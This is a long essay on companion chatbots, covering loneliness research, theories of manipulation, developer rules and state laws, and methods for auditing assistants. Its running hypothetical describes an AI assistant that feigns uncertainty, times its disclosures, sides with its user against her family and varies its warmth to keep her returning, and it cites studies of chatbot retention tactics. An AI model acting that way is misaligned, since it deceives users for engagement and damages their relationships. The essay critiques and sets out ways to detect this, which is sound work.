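Several studies have found that companion chatbots relieve loneliness. PsyPost's *Interaction with the Replika social chatbot can alleviate loneliness, study finds* reports that people in one study were less lonely after using Replika. Khazanah Research Institute's *AI Companionship I* cites research in which an AI companion helped about as much as talking to another person. For someone alone at two in the morning, a chatbot may be the only relief available.

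Chatbots seem to compare less favourably with people when the contact is repeated. beSpacific's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot* describes a 2026 study by Ruo-Ning Li, Dunigan Folk and co-authors, which found that contact over time with a randomly chosen human peer reduced loneliness more than contact with a chatbot designed to be highly supportive.

Other researchers have followed people who decided for themselves whether to use chatbots. In a study described in PsyPost's *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, lonelier people later used chatbots more, and people who used chatbots more later became lonelier by one measure but not by another. Following people over time helps establish which change came first, but it doesn't rule out a common cause. For example, a divorce could lead someone to start using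 a chatbot within days and leave them lonelier for a year.

A Finnish team led by Aalto University tried to deal with this by using a comparison group. HIIT's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* describes the study, which covered two years and compared changes in companion users' Reddit posts with changes in the posts of similar people. The users came to write more about loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts, but they also expressed grief more openly and wrote more about other people. Matching can only account for differences that show up in the data, and forum posts are an imperfect guide to how people feel.

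### Companion users and their well-being

The most prominent survey, *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026. It covered 1,131 American users of Character.AI. More intensive users reported higher well-being, but those who used chatbots for companionship reported lower well-being. Only 12% named companionship as their main purpose, but 51% described their favourite chatbot in terms such as "friend" or "partner".

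The apparent link between intensive use and higher well-being is uncertain. The researchers' intensity scale covers how connected people feel to their chatbots as well as how much time they spend with them, so it partly measures enthusiasm. Among the 237 people who donated chat histories, the link was not clear.

The negative finding about companionship use was more robust, since it appeared with all three ways the researchers identified such use. The difference was moderate. Among people with the same number of close friends and relatives, those who used chatbots mainly for companionship scored 0.22 lower. By comparison, a difference of one standard deviation in the number of close friends and relatives was associated with a 0.49 difference in score.

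Zhang and colleagues also looked for signs that chatbots make up for missing friends. People with few close ties were more likely to seek companionship from a chatbot. But having few ties mattered about as much to the well-being of people who used chatbots for companionship as to that of other users. It should have mattered less to them if chatbots made up for the missing ties.

The survey questioned people only once, so it can't show that companionship lowers well-being. The chat histories give reason to suspect that low well-being often leads people to seek companionship from the app. Among the conversations in which people revealed most about themselves, 61% involved emotional distress and 18% suicidal thoughts, and people in that state were probably unwell before they opened the app. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026)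 therefore has a stronger headline than the evidence supports.

### Is it an addiction?

Researchers disagree about whether the terms "attachment" and "addiction" apply to people's relationships with AI. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) reports on a 12-study review led by the clinical psychologist Onour Impram and published in *Addictive Behaviors Reports*. The reviewers concluded that people form meaningful bonds with robots and chatbots, but that these studies don't establish true attachment or a distinct addiction.

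"Attachment" and "problematic use" have strict meanings here. In attachment theory, a person who is attached to someone wants to stay close to them, turns to them in distress, relies on them for the security to explore, and suffers when they are apart. Problematic use means losing control over a habit, letting it crowd out other priorities, or continuing it despite harm. Seeking reassurance from a chatbot every night does not by itself meet either definition.

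This is a fair warning against imprecise language, but it is weak evidence that chatbot addiction doesn't exist. The 12 studies cover physical robots and older scripted programs as well as modern chatbots. The reviewers had lost the records of their original search and don't claim to have found every relevant study. Dagnino, Fante and Passarelli (2026) also call the field fragmented in their review, *Addicted, attached, or just delegating*, and ask for clearer definitions and more experiments.

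Even the British trial could not have met the strict standards. It measured distress at separation and the wish to bring problems to the chatbot, but not whether the chatbot made people feel secure enough to explore. It was also too short, because the World Health Organization's criteria for gaming disorder, one possible model for a diagnosis, normally require the problem to persist for 12 months.

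Some users are clearly attached, in the everyday sense. Harvard D3 describes a study in which Replika users felt closer to their companion than to anyone except a family member, while users of a general-purpose assistant ranked it below their human relationships. Boles (2026), in *Chatbot attachment issues*, reports that some users grieved when an update changed their companion's personality. Their grief shows that the companion mattered to them, but not that it harmed them, because people also grieve for things that were good for them.

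*The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) argues that chatbot addiction is real. The researchers analysed 334 Reddit posts and comments about compulsive chatbot use and found that people described familiar signs of behavioural addiction, including conflict with the rest of their lives and relapse after trying to quit. Some were absorbed in role-play, others in a companion, and others in asking endless questions. Because the researchers searched for words such as "addiction" and "hooked", the posts show what people who think they have a problem experience, but not how common the problem is.

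When users in these accounts explain what hooked them, they mostly describe ease, though they may not notice when suspense keeps them engaged. Shen and colleagues trace the dependence to what they call the AI Genie, the ability to get exactly what one wants with almost no effort. That sounds much more like constant agreement than like the friction of an assistant that is sometimes distant and sometimes argues.

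In *Frictionless Love*, Agarwal, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied a wider sample of 248,830 posts from seven Reddit communities about AI companions. They extracted 8,207 descriptions of interactions and inferred signs of addiction from the wording. Posts about romantic partners more often suggested strong attachment or use of the chatbot to manage moods. Posts about chatbots that acted as coaches or guardians more often described disruption to people's lives and relationships. Nobody diagnosed these users, and people may complain about a coach more readily than about a lover. Still, the pattern is a reason not to treat affection as the main warning sign. Ruth isn't in love with her assistant, but it could take up her evenings and strain her family without her ever feeling attached to it.

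## If users are content, when is it manipulation?

Whether Ruth's assistant manipulates her is a separate question from how it affects her, because manipulation and dependence on the assistant can each occur without the other.

It isn't enough to point out that the assistant adjusts doubt and disagreement to suit her, because respectable people do that too. A crime novelist withholds the murderer's name for 300 pages. A therapist treating obsessive worry may refuse the reassurance a client asks for, having explained beforehand that reassurance feeds the worry. Four examples help to show where the difference lies:

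- A tutor knows the answer to a problem but gives only a hint, so that the pupil will work it out.
- An online game gives a player who has lost twice an opponent she can probably beat, because she is then less likely to quit. She believes the game pairs people by skill.
- An assistant is confident which of two endings is better but says it is torn, because users stay longer while a question is open.
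- A companion chatbot picks a quarrel with a user who asked for one, knows it is an act and can stop it at any time.

### Four accounts of manipulation

Many philosophers hold that manipulation bypasses a person's reason. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein, for instance, counts an influence as manipulative if it doesn't sufficiently engage people's capacity to reflect and deliberate. By this standard, the tutor's hint isn't manipulative, because it makes the pupil think more, but the arranged win is, because it lifts the player's mood just when she might have asked herself whether to stop.

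This account does not easily fit the feigned doubt. A user who is told that the question is open reasonably concludes that it is worth discussing further. The assistant has given her a false premise rather than bypassed her reasoning. Sunstein's definition can be stretched to cover this, but "bypassing" then no longer explains what is wrong. The quarrel raises the opposite problem. It stirs up anger without offering reasons, but the user chose it after thinking about it, much as people choose to see a tragedy.

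Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum proposed in 2019 that manipulation is hidden influence that subverts a person's power to decide for herself. Bengio and colleagues' similar definition refers to a lack of full awareness. The hidden-influence definition classifies the four examples much as most people would. But some manipulation is open. A companion app that answers a goodbye with "Please don't leave, I need you!" hides very little, and people in De Freitas and colleagues' experiments felt manipulated by lines like that.

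The philosopher Robert Noggle's 1996 account of manipulation can explain those lines. He argued that a manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards the manipulator thinks they should meet. A user who logs off has done the chatbot no wrong, so guilt would be misplaced. Feigned doubt is a clear case of manipulation because it creates a false belief. The arranged win is less clear, because the player really did win but may wrongly conclude that she is improving.

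Michael Klenk's 2021 account of manipulation covers cases that involve no trickery, such as when Ruth's assistant dwells on a justified doubt to bring her back. Klenk holds that a manipulator aims at some effect and doesn't care whether the method shows the other person good reasons for it. Moti Gorin had argued in 2014 that a manipulator can even use sound arguments, if he uses them only because they work. Ruth's assistant is indifferent in Klenk's sense because its style follows her habits and not the evidence.

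| Manipulation is... | Tutor's hint | Arranged win | Feigned doubt | Requested quarrel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bypassing reason | No | Yes | Unclear | Unclear |
| Hidden influence | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Trickery into faulty attitudes | No | If she draws the wrong conclusion | Yes | No |
| Indifference to reasons | No | Yes | Yes | Depends on why it happens |

In the last entry, the companion is responding to the user's reasons if it quarrels because she asked it to. But if the system would have found a pretext anyway, because quarrels increase return visits, her request merely coincided with the quarrel.

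Klenk's account also counts many seemingly harmless things as manipulation, such as a café playing slow music so that customers will linger, or a novelist adding a cliffhanger only to sell the sequel. One can accept that these are mildly manipulative and not worth worrying about, but then calling something manipulative doesn't tell us how bad it is.

The indifference account is probably the most useful of the four for chatbots, because it concerns how a system chooses its replies and doesn't require any of them to be false. Disclosure also matters. The novelist's reader knows that the novelist is withholding the ending, and bought the book partly for that reason. The therapist's client knows why the reassurance has stopped, and the treatment succeeds when he no longer needs it. Ruth doesn't know that her assistant's coolness has a purpose, and the coolness counts as a success if she comes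 back.

### Does contentment excuse it?

A defender of the assistant might reply that Ruth is happy with it, and that an outsider has no business overruling her. Set out in full, the argument is:

1. Ruth is content with the assistant.
2. If someone is content with an influence on her, it isn't bad for her.
3. If an influence isn't bad for someone, it doesn't wrong her.
4. So the assistant doesn't wrong Ruth.

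Premise 1 is an empirical claim, and return visits are poor evidence for it, since people can want a thing more even as they like it less. But suppose it is true.

One objection to premise 2 is that the influence may have produced the contentment. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the political theorist Jon Elster discussed people who stop wanting what they can't have, like the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Suppose Ruth would have rated the importance of being close to her sister at 9 out of 10 in January, but rates it at 3 in June, after six months of hearing from the assistant that her sister is selfish. The assistant has harmed her a great deal by her January standards, but only a little by her June standards. We can't use her contentment in June to decide which standards to apply, because the assistant helped to set the June standards.

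This objection is too broad if it applies to every influence that changes what people want. A good music teacher also changes the tastes by which the pupil later judges the lessons. John Christman suggested in 1991 that what matters is how the change came about. Roughly, a preference is a person's own if she wouldn't have resisted the process that formed it, had she paid attention to that process. The music pupil could watch every step of the teaching and approve. Ruth might well have resisted if she had seen that the assistant's opinion of her sister changed with her moods.

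A different objection to premise 2 comes from Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), which imagines an "experience machine" that could give people any experiences they liked, such as writing a great novel, while they floated in a tank. Nozick thought most of us would refuse to plug in for life, because we want to do things, not just feel as though we have. If so, contentment isn't all that matters to us. Ruth wants to write good stories and to be fair to her sister, and an assistant can make her feel that she has managed both when she hasn't.

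Nozick's example is weaker evidence than it seems. In a 2010 study, the philosopher Felipe De Brigard asked students to imagine learning that they were already in such a machine. When he told them nothing about their real lives, close to half chose to stay. People may therefore refuse the machine partly because they prefer whatever life they are used to. But about half of the students still chose to leave a familiar life for a real one they knew nothing about.

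Premise 3 fails even if contentment is all that matters for well-being. The legal philosopher Arthur Ripstein gives the example of a stranger who lets himself into your house while you are out, naps in your bed and leaves without a trace. You are no worse off and may never find out, but he has still wronged you, because you have the right to decide who uses your house. Ruth could likewise complain that the assistant decided how much of her evening and her family life to give up, when that decision was hers. The argument also leaves out her sister and father, who haven't agreed to anything.

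A more promising defence is that Ruth would still be content if she knew everything. Suppose someone told her, "It sounds unsure about your stories because you come back when it does." If she didn't mind and kept using it, her contentment would be a much stronger defence. If she felt cheated, she had been content with something other than what she was getting, and her earlier satisfaction can't be treated as consent.

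This test has weaknesses. After months with the assistant, Ruth may defend it out of loyalty, so the influence that corrupted her preferences can also corrupt her answer. People also sometimes recoil from harmless facts about how things work. And some good things depend on not knowing, such as a surprise party or a film with a twist. For these, consent to the general kind of thing is usually enough, and a person can give it in advance, as the user who asked for a quarrel did. But asking for an argument about politics doesn't mean she agreed to three days of sulking from the companion. Researchers can ask real users the question after telling them how a system works, as the section on detection among users discusses.

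Users' contentment therefore doesn't rule out manipulation by itself, but if they know what the system is doing and are still content, that remains a strong defence. It would justify the quarrel, and probably most arranged wins in a game that explained its matchmaking. It couldn't easily justify the feigned doubt, which stops working once the user knows that the assistant has already made up its mind.

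### Can a system without intentions manipulate?

Most accounts of manipulation assume that the manipulator is trying to do something. Noggle's account depends on the manipulator's own standards, so on a strict reading it can't apply to a system that has none. Sometimes the company is an obvious candidate for the manipulator instead, as xAI seems to be for Ani's jealousy. It is a less obvious candidate in Williams and colleagues' study, where nobody told the model to talk users out of their bookings.

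Asking why a behaviour exists can help identify manipulation. Some orchids look and smell enough like female wasps that males try to mate with them and so spread their pollen. An orchid intends nothing, but it has these features because of their effect on wasps, and biologists call this deception. Similarly, training can give a chatbot a style of reply because of how that style affects users. In 2023, Micah Carroll and co-authors made a similar proposal to treat a system as intending an effect if it behaves as though it were choosing its actions to bring that effect about, whatever is going on inside it.

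Klenk's account adapts especially well to AI systems. If a system is scored only on return visits, its score doesn't depend on whether the user had good reasons to return, so training makes the system indifferent to those reasons.

This is enough to call the system's influence manipulative, but not to blame the system. Blame depends on what people knew. A company that never checks what its training rewarded is careless. A company that releases the model after its tests reveal the pattern has adopted the aim itself.

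### What developers have promised

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, states that Claude should not flatter people or try to increase their engagement or reliance when this doesn't serve them. Anthropic wants Claude to be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, someone we go back to because they add something to our lives and not because we feel compelled. Reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. For example, someone who asks for a piece of code may not want to learn to write it, but the situation is different if they have said they want to improve.

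The constitution also rules out techniques that exploit psychological weaknesses or bypass a person's rational agency, and it treats reluctance to disclose an influence as a warning sign. Anthropic has in effect combined the bypassing and hidden-influence accounts. Feigned doubt would break these rules and a separate one against conveying less confidence than Claude has. The tutor's hint would be fine for a pupil who wants to learn. The quarrel would also be fine, because the honesty rules cover sincere statements and not role-play the user has set up. That exception would not by itself excuse a companion that used quarrels to build reliance.

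OpenAI's equivalent is its Model Spec. In the 2025 versions, OpenAI told its models not to steer users to serve the models' own agenda, including by concealing relevant facts or emphasising them selectively. It also ranked confident right answers above hedged right ones, so feigned doubt would be a fault even if nobody could show a motive. In October 2025, the company added a section asking models to support users' ties to other people and not to encourage isolation or emotional reliance, which bears directly on Ruth's sister. It is less clear whether a habit that training produced by accident would count as an "agenda".

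Both documents state aims that models don't always meet, as GPT-4o's flattery in April 2025 showed. Neither applies to a game's matchmaking software.

### The clause California dropped

California lawmakers came close to banning variable rewards in chatbots for all users. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 243 (Padilla)* (2025) analyses the March 2025 version of a state bill on companion chatbots. That version would have required operators to take reasonable steps to stop a chatbot from rewarding users at times they couldn't predict or after a number of actions that kept changing. Operators would also have had to stop it from encouraging people to use it more or reply more often. California's branch of the American Academy of Pediatrics supported the bill and wrote that such rewards can lead to compulsive use.

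The clause would probably have covered the feigned doubt, as a way of encouraging more use. But it was very broad, with no exception for users who knew what they were getting, so the requested quarrel might also have violated it if making up afterwards counted as a reward. An AI tutor that could also keep up a relationship with its pupils might have had to justify its hints. Even an honest critic's praise comes at unpredictable intervals, because the quality of people's work varies.

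The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected on free speech grounds. According to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 243* (2025), the group argued that the state would need a compelling interest and a narrowly drawn rule, and that chatbot addiction was not clearly serious enough to justify restricting what all users, including adults, could experience.

On 3 July, the bill still targeted "engagement-maximizing strategies that manipulate users emotionally", according to the California Legislature's *SB 243 (Padilla and Becker)* (2025). The 4 September version no longer contained those provisions or the requirement for outside audits. The floor analysis doesn't explain why. KFI AM 640's *Advocates Criticize Changes to AI Chatbot Safety Bill* (2025) reported that the pediatricians and some online safety groups had withdrawn their support.

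The final law, reproduced in LegiScan's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), has no reward clause and would not cover any of the four examples. It requires operators to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, to tell users they are talking to an AI if they might think otherwise, and to remind known minors every three hours to take a break.

### Three states' rules for minors

Oregon and Washington then took up what California had dropped, but only for minors. Both laws take effect on 1 January 2027.

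The Oregon Legislative Assembly's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026) requires operators to take reasonable measures to stop an AI companion from giving minors a system of rewards or affirmations in order to reinforce behaviour or maximise the time they spend. This covers rewards given "either on a variable schedule or otherwise", so constant flattery could break the rule too, although summaries such as Gluck's *Comparison of Chatbot Laws* (2026) describe it as a rule about variable rewards. The law also bars companions from answering a minor's goodbye by simulating loneliness or trying to make them feel guilty.

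This law doesn't clearly cover feigned doubt, because doubt is neither a reward nor an affirmation. A lawyer might argue that an assistant pretending not to know something misrepresents its capabilities, which the law also forbids. The companion's quarrel would probably be lawful unless it began when the user tried to leave, or the companion used the reconciliation to keep her talking. Oregon exempts software that operates solely for education, so the law doesn't apply to the tutor.

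The reward rule also depends on purpose. If training produced a pattern of praise that nobody asked for, an operator could say that keeping minors online was not its purpose. The outcome of a lawsuit could therefore depend on the philosophers' question about intention.

The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026) comes closer to a rule about effects. It requires operators to take reasonable measures to prevent "manipulative engagement techniques" that cause a chatbot to start or prolong an emotional relationship with a minor. Its examples include prompting the user to return for companionship, discouraging breaks, and output designed to promote isolation from family or friends. If Ruth were 16, siding with her against her sister might fall under the last example. The list isn't exhaustive, so the bill could also cover feigned doubt or a quarrel that prolonged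 an emotional relationship. It has no exception for a minor who asked for the quarrel.

Such a broad law has drawbacks. *The Rest of the West* (2026), an analysis by the privacy think tank FPF, points out that the law doesn't define "excessive praise" and that the rule on isolation may be hard to apply where a minor's family is abusive. A chatbot that tells a teenager to keep away from a violent father is promoting isolation, but for a good reason.

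California legislated on the subject again in September 2026 with Adam's Law, which OpenAI supported, as Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*. The law's main duties begin in July 2027. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) requires reasonable measures to stop chatbots from flattering children out of proportion to the context, encouraging them to rely on the chatbot for emotional support, or discouraging breaks. The barred conduct also includes claiming to be capable of emotion, so a companion that said it was hurt during a quarrel could break the law even if the child had asked for the scene. The list doesn't mention variable rewards or false doubt.

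The default settings may matter more than the list. Unless a parent changes them, an operator must limit children to one hour per session and two hours a day, and turn off the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations. Some exceptions apply to those aged 16 and over. Ruth's assistant depends on remembering earlier conversations, so the memory rule would block most of what it does without anyone having to prove manipulation.

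These laws may reach further than companion apps for children. Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Adam's Law*, expect California's definition to include some general-purpose chatbots, because it depends on what a system can do rather than how a company markets it. They note that operators must either determine every user's age or protect everyone as if they were children.

### Rules that cover adults

Ruth is an adult, so she would have to look elsewhere for protection. Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, protects people of any age. It bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only if those techniques appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and cause or are reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

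Feigned doubt is deceptive and can change a decision, but half an hour of extra conversation isn't significant harm. The case would be stronger if months of it damaged someone's health or finances. The harm may also fall on another person, so in principle harm to Ruth's sister or father counts. Under the Act's preamble, the provider need not have intended the harm, which avoids some of Oregon's difficulty with purpose. The arranged win would need similar proof of harm, while the user who requested a quarrel made an informed decision.

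China's internet regulator went further in its December 2025 draft rules on human-like AI services. The draft barred providers from designing services to replace social contact, control users' psychology or induce dependence. It also prohibited "emotional traps" that lead users into unreasonable decisions, and services that damage people's relationships. Providers would have had to remind people to pause after two hours of continuous use and let them leave easily. The draft describes Ruth's assistant better than any of the Western laws do, although the phrase "unreasonable decisions" leaves a regulator a lot of discretion.

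The table gives a rough reading of how each rule would apply to the four examples, assuming for the state laws that the user is a minor:

| Rule | Tutor's hint | Arranged win | Feigned doubt | Requested quarrel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's constitution | No | Not covered | Yes | No, unless it builds reliance |
| OpenAI's Model Spec | No | Not covered | Yes | No, unless it builds reliance |
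| California SB 243, March 2025 | Possibly | No | Probably | Possibly |
| California SB 243, final | No | No | No | No |
| Oregon SB 1546 | No | No | Possibly | Only if used to prolong use |
| Washington HB 2225 | No | No | Possibly | Possibly |
| California, Adam's Law | No | No | Only if it discourages breaks | If the chatbot claims feelings |
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | No | Only with significant harm | Only with significant harm | Unlikely |
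| China's 2025 draft | No | No | Probably | Unclear |

No state law covers the arranged win, because the laws apply to software that holds conversations, and matchmaking software doesn't. The feigned doubt is the clearest manipulation of the four, but no law in the table lists it. Legislators have mostly listed behaviour that a parent could recognise in a transcript, such as flattery or pleading, and feigned doubt is harder to recognise because it looks like modesty.

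Enforcement is also a problem when users are content. Oregon's law lets individuals who have suffered a loss or other injury sue to recover at least $1,000 per violation, but satisfied users are unlikely to have suffered one or to want to sue. Adam's Law relies less on complaints, because public prosecutors can bring cases and operators must submit to independent audits. Auditors would still need a way to tell whether an assistant is unsure or has just learned to sound that way.

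## How could tests of the model reveal it?

An auditor who read Ruth's conversations would find an assistant that is unsure about a story, warm on Tuesday and slightly cool on Wednesday. An honest assistant could have written every one of those replies. Its style would vary for different reasons, but a single reply contains almost no information about those reasons.

The evidence has to come from comparisons. Let *q* be everything that bears on the right answer, such as the story and the question, and let *u* be the user's state. For an honest assistant,

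*P*(verdict | *q*, *u* = settled) = *P*(verdict | *q*, *u* = about to leave)

The model's stated confidence and the facts it mentions should also stay the same. Its tone may differ, since considerate people also speak more gently to someone who is upset. A tester therefore has to decide beforehand what should not change.

Testers have an advantage over a system that is learning about Ruth, because that system observes each of her evenings only once. A tester can reset the assistant's memory to the same point and run the same evening 400 times in each state, which is enough to detect a ten-point change in its replies.

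### A settled user and one about to leave

A tester could give the assistant Ruth's story and ask which of two endings is better, using two versions of the test that differ only in one line of the record of past sessions. In the first version, Ruth has written that she will be back tomorrow as usual. In the second, she has written that she may cancel her subscription. If the assistant says it is torn in 40% of its replies to the first version and 55% of its replies to the second, the story can't explain the difference.

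Sympathy might explain the difference, though, because someone who is thinking of leaving may sound unhappy, and an assistant may hedge more with unhappy people. A third version, in which Ruth has had a bad day at work but says nothing about leaving, would help to test this. If the assistant still sounds torn 54% of the time, it is reacting to her mood, whereas if the figure is 41%, it is reacting to the prospect of losing her.

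The tester also has to choose the right sign that a user is about to leave. Real users seldom announce it, but they may write shorter messages or stay away for a few days. Training might also have attached the behaviour to a cue that nobody would think of, like the favourite colour in Williams and colleagues' experiment. A company can look for such cues by taking the records of people who later left and people who stayed, adding the same new question to the end of each, and comparing the model's replies. Because the records differ in many ways, this comparison is better for finding a suspicious cue than for proving what it does. The tester can then change that cue alone to measure its effect.

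### The same quarrel from both sides

Klem and Peters tested side-taking by having each party tell the same quarrel, and found that some models often cleared both. Two narrators usually supply different facts, however, so a model can fairly reach different verdicts. A stricter test sets out the facts once, in neutral words, and changes only the line that identifies the writer as Ruth or her sister. The measure is

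side-taking = share of verdicts for Ruth when Ruth writes − share of verdicts for Ruth when her sister writes

An assistant that decides in Ruth's favour 70% of the time when she writes and 30% of the time when her sister writes scores 40 points, the difference between the two rates. Having a neighbour ask about the sisters instead gives a baseline, because the neighbour is on neither side.

A high score shows sycophancy, which is common and can be explained without supposing that the assistant is trying to keep users. To find out whether the assistant is managing Ruth, the tester has to combine this test with the previous one. A merely sycophantic assistant would score about 40 points whether or not Ruth seemed likely to leave. If the score rose to 60 when she had been away for four days, the assistant would be taking her side partly because she might not come back. The tester can also add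 the bank statements that show her sister paying their father's bills, and check whether they change the assistant's verdict as much for a user who is about to leave as for a settled one.

### What the assistant adds when pressed

A tester can test for feigned doubt by looking for the preference it hides. After the assistant says it is torn, the tester asks, "If you had to pick one, which would it be?" in 100 separate copies of the conversation. If the copies split evenly, the doubt was probably real. If 95 pick the new ending, the assistant had a clear preference but described itself as undecided.

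The same method can reveal withheld information. The tester compares the first answer with the answer to a neutral follow-up, such as "Is there anything else that matters here?" Suppose the assistant mentions the decisive flaw in an ending in 20% of first answers and 90% of second ones. That may only mean the assistant keeps its answers short. The difference becomes suspicious if first answers are equally short for all users but omit the flaw more often for those who tend to stay in a conversation while a question is unresolved.

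Pressing a model can distort its answer. Pulipaka and colleagues found that models often give way to a user who pushes for a particular answer. A model may also invent something to satisfy a request for more. The tester should therefore avoid hinting at an answer, and count only additions that are true and appear consistently across copies of the model.

### Simulated relationships

Detecting a pattern of warm and cool evenings requires a longer test. One language model can play a user for, say, 60 evenings, while another grades the assistant's warmth on each of them. A correlation between warmth and signs of leaving would be ambiguous, because the signs could affect the assistant's warmth, but a cool evening could also make the user drift away. The tester should therefore choose at random the evenings on which the simulated user shows such a sign.

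A more efficient test copies one relationship and varies what happens next. The tester saves everything on evening 30, then runs evening 31 several hundred times with a sign that the user might leave and several hundred times without one. Both sets share the same past, so any average difference in the model's warmth comes from the sign.

Even so, an assistant that warms to someone who sounds disappointed may only be polite. Ruth's assistant specifically uses coolness on a person who comes back after it. To test for that, the tester can create two simulated users who say the same things, one of whom has usually returned after cool conversations and the other after warm ones. An assistant that had a steady personality or was merely kind would treat them alike. If the assistant became cooler with the first user, it would be hard to find an innocent explanation.

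All these tests have to run on the product people use, with its memory switched on and the company's own instructions in place. Tests on fresh accounts or through the developers' interface would miss too much. Simulated users are also only as realistic as their scripts. The tests won't show how the assistant treats someone who enjoys losing an argument one night in five unless a script includes such a user.

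### Confidence that is right on average

Stated confidence is the easiest part of this to check, since a tester can ask questions with known answers. But averages can hide the problem. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time and gives half of its users more confidence than it should, and the other half less:

| | Users who like certainty | Users who come back for doubt | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
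| Stated confidence | 90% | 70% | 80% |
| How often it is right | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Error | +10 points | −10 points | 0 |

The last column looks perfect even though the model misleads every user by ten points. This error can change what users do. If people stop asking once they are 75% sure, the first group leaves with an answer and the second keeps talking, although both received equally good advice.

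A common measure of accuracy, the Brier score, would barely register the problem. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting 1 for right and 0 for wrong, so lower is better. A model that said 80% to everyone would score 0.16. This one scores

0.8 × (1 − 0.9)² + 0.2 × (0 − 0.9)² = 0.17

for the first group, and also 0.17 for the second. A developer comparing two versions could easily put a difference of 0.01 down to chance.

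Sorting the answers by stated confidence does reveal it, because 80% of the answers are right whether the stated confidence is 90% or 70%. But this standard check can fail in a slightly different case. Suppose one group mostly asks questions that the model gets right 70% of the time, the other mostly asks questions that it gets right 90% of the time, and the model's stated confidence is always 80%. Its answers are right 80% of the time overall, yet it is overconfident with the first group and underconfident with the second. The model may just be unable to tell hard questions from easy ones. Putting the same questions to it on behalf of both groups would settle this, because an honest model would give both the same number.

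An assistant could pass every such test and still time honest statements to hold attention. It could be 80% sure of an ending and say so, but mention the one real weakness only when Ruth says goodnight. This would work like the hint of one more thing in De Freitas and colleagues' experiment. A tester can check for it by having a simulated user say goodnight after five messages in one version and after 20 in another. If the discussion itself prompts the assistant to mention the weakness, it should do so at about the same point in both. If the mention moves with the goodbye, the goodbye probably triggers it.

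### What existing benchmarks measure

Published tests don't go this far. The best known, *DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), uses 660 prompts written to draw out six kinds of dark pattern. Fourteen models answered each prompt once, and three other language models judged the answers. On average, the models showed the targeted pattern 48% of the time. The figure was 77% for "user retention" and 13% for sycophancy.

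Sycophancy and retention tactics didn't always occur together. Claude 3 Opus was sycophantic in 1% of its answers to the relevant prompts but used retention tactics in 84%, so a company that tested only for sycophancy would have missed the retention tactics. The rate of retention tactics ranged from 41% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 97% for Llama 3 70B, which suggests that developers can influence it.

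The 77% isn't the rate in everyday use, because the prompts were meant to provoke the behaviour, and all 14 models are now old. The name "user retention" is also misleading. Kran and colleagues define it as trying to foster a sense of friendship, especially in ways that misrepresent what the chatbot is, and they didn't measure whether anyone would have stayed. Akbulut and colleagues found that counting tactics is a poor guide to their effect.

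*INTIMA* (Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite, 2025) comes closer to testing the effect of a user's state. The researchers collected detailed Reddit accounts of AI companionship and identified behaviours such as naming the chatbot or preferring it to people. They then used language models to write 368 messages of the kind such users might send, and gave them to Gemma-3, Phi-4, o3-mini and Claude Sonnet 4. Another model scored each reply for traits that encourage companionship, such as claiming feelings or prolonging the conversation, and traits that set limits, such as suggesting help from a person.

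All four models encouraged companionship more than they limited it, Gemma-3 most and Phi-4 least. The researchers were most concerned that models set fewer limits when users seemed more vulnerable, though this pattern varied between models. Claude was the most likely to resist being treated as a person when users spoke of love or friendship, but among the least likely to set limits when they described loneliness or grief. When a user with depression called their conversations a lifesaver, Phi-4 recommended a mental health professional and Claude offered sympathy.

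This shows that replies can depend on what users reveal about themselves, but it doesn't show why, because the messages from vulnerable users also differed from the others in topic and wording. Kaffee and colleagues also observed that the models used much the same supportive tone for casual friendship as for intense attachment, which is evidence against the models adjusting finely to each person. But each model received only one message, so it had no history to adjust to.

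### Inferring what a chatbot is rewarded for

INTIMA counts a follow-up question as a retention tactic when it prolongs a conversation beyond what the user needs. A more recent audit treats follow-up questions as a good sign, because they help distressed people think instead of brooding. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (Chu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) therefore estimates how each chatbot's replies depend on what the user has just said, rather than adding up good and bad replies. This approach is much closer to what a test for Ruth's assistant would need.

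The analysis covered about 47,000 messages from conversations with three systems. Users of Replika and Character.AI donated some of the conversations. The rest came from a study in which 110 people talked weekly for four weeks to GPT-4.1, which had a memory of earlier sessions. A language model sorted each user message into one of five states, such as distress about an event, distress from within, or a request for help. It sorted each reply into one of seven kinds, including advice, sympathy, agreement and follow-up questions.

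The researchers then used inverse reinforcement learning, which starts from behaviour and looks for a reward that would explain it. It assumes that

*π*(*a* | *s*) ∝ exp *Q*(*s*, *a*)

where *π*(*a* | *s*) is the probability of reply *a* when the user is in state *s*, and *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the value of that reply, including its effect on what the user says next. If a chatbot answers distress with a question 60% of the time and with advice 20% of the time, the question must be worth ln(0.6/0.2), or about 1.1, more than the advice.

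As the example suggests, the inferred values largely restate how often each reply occurs. On held-out conversations, Chu and colleagues' method predicted replies about as well overall as simple counts did. It was more useful for rare states, where counts are unreliable.

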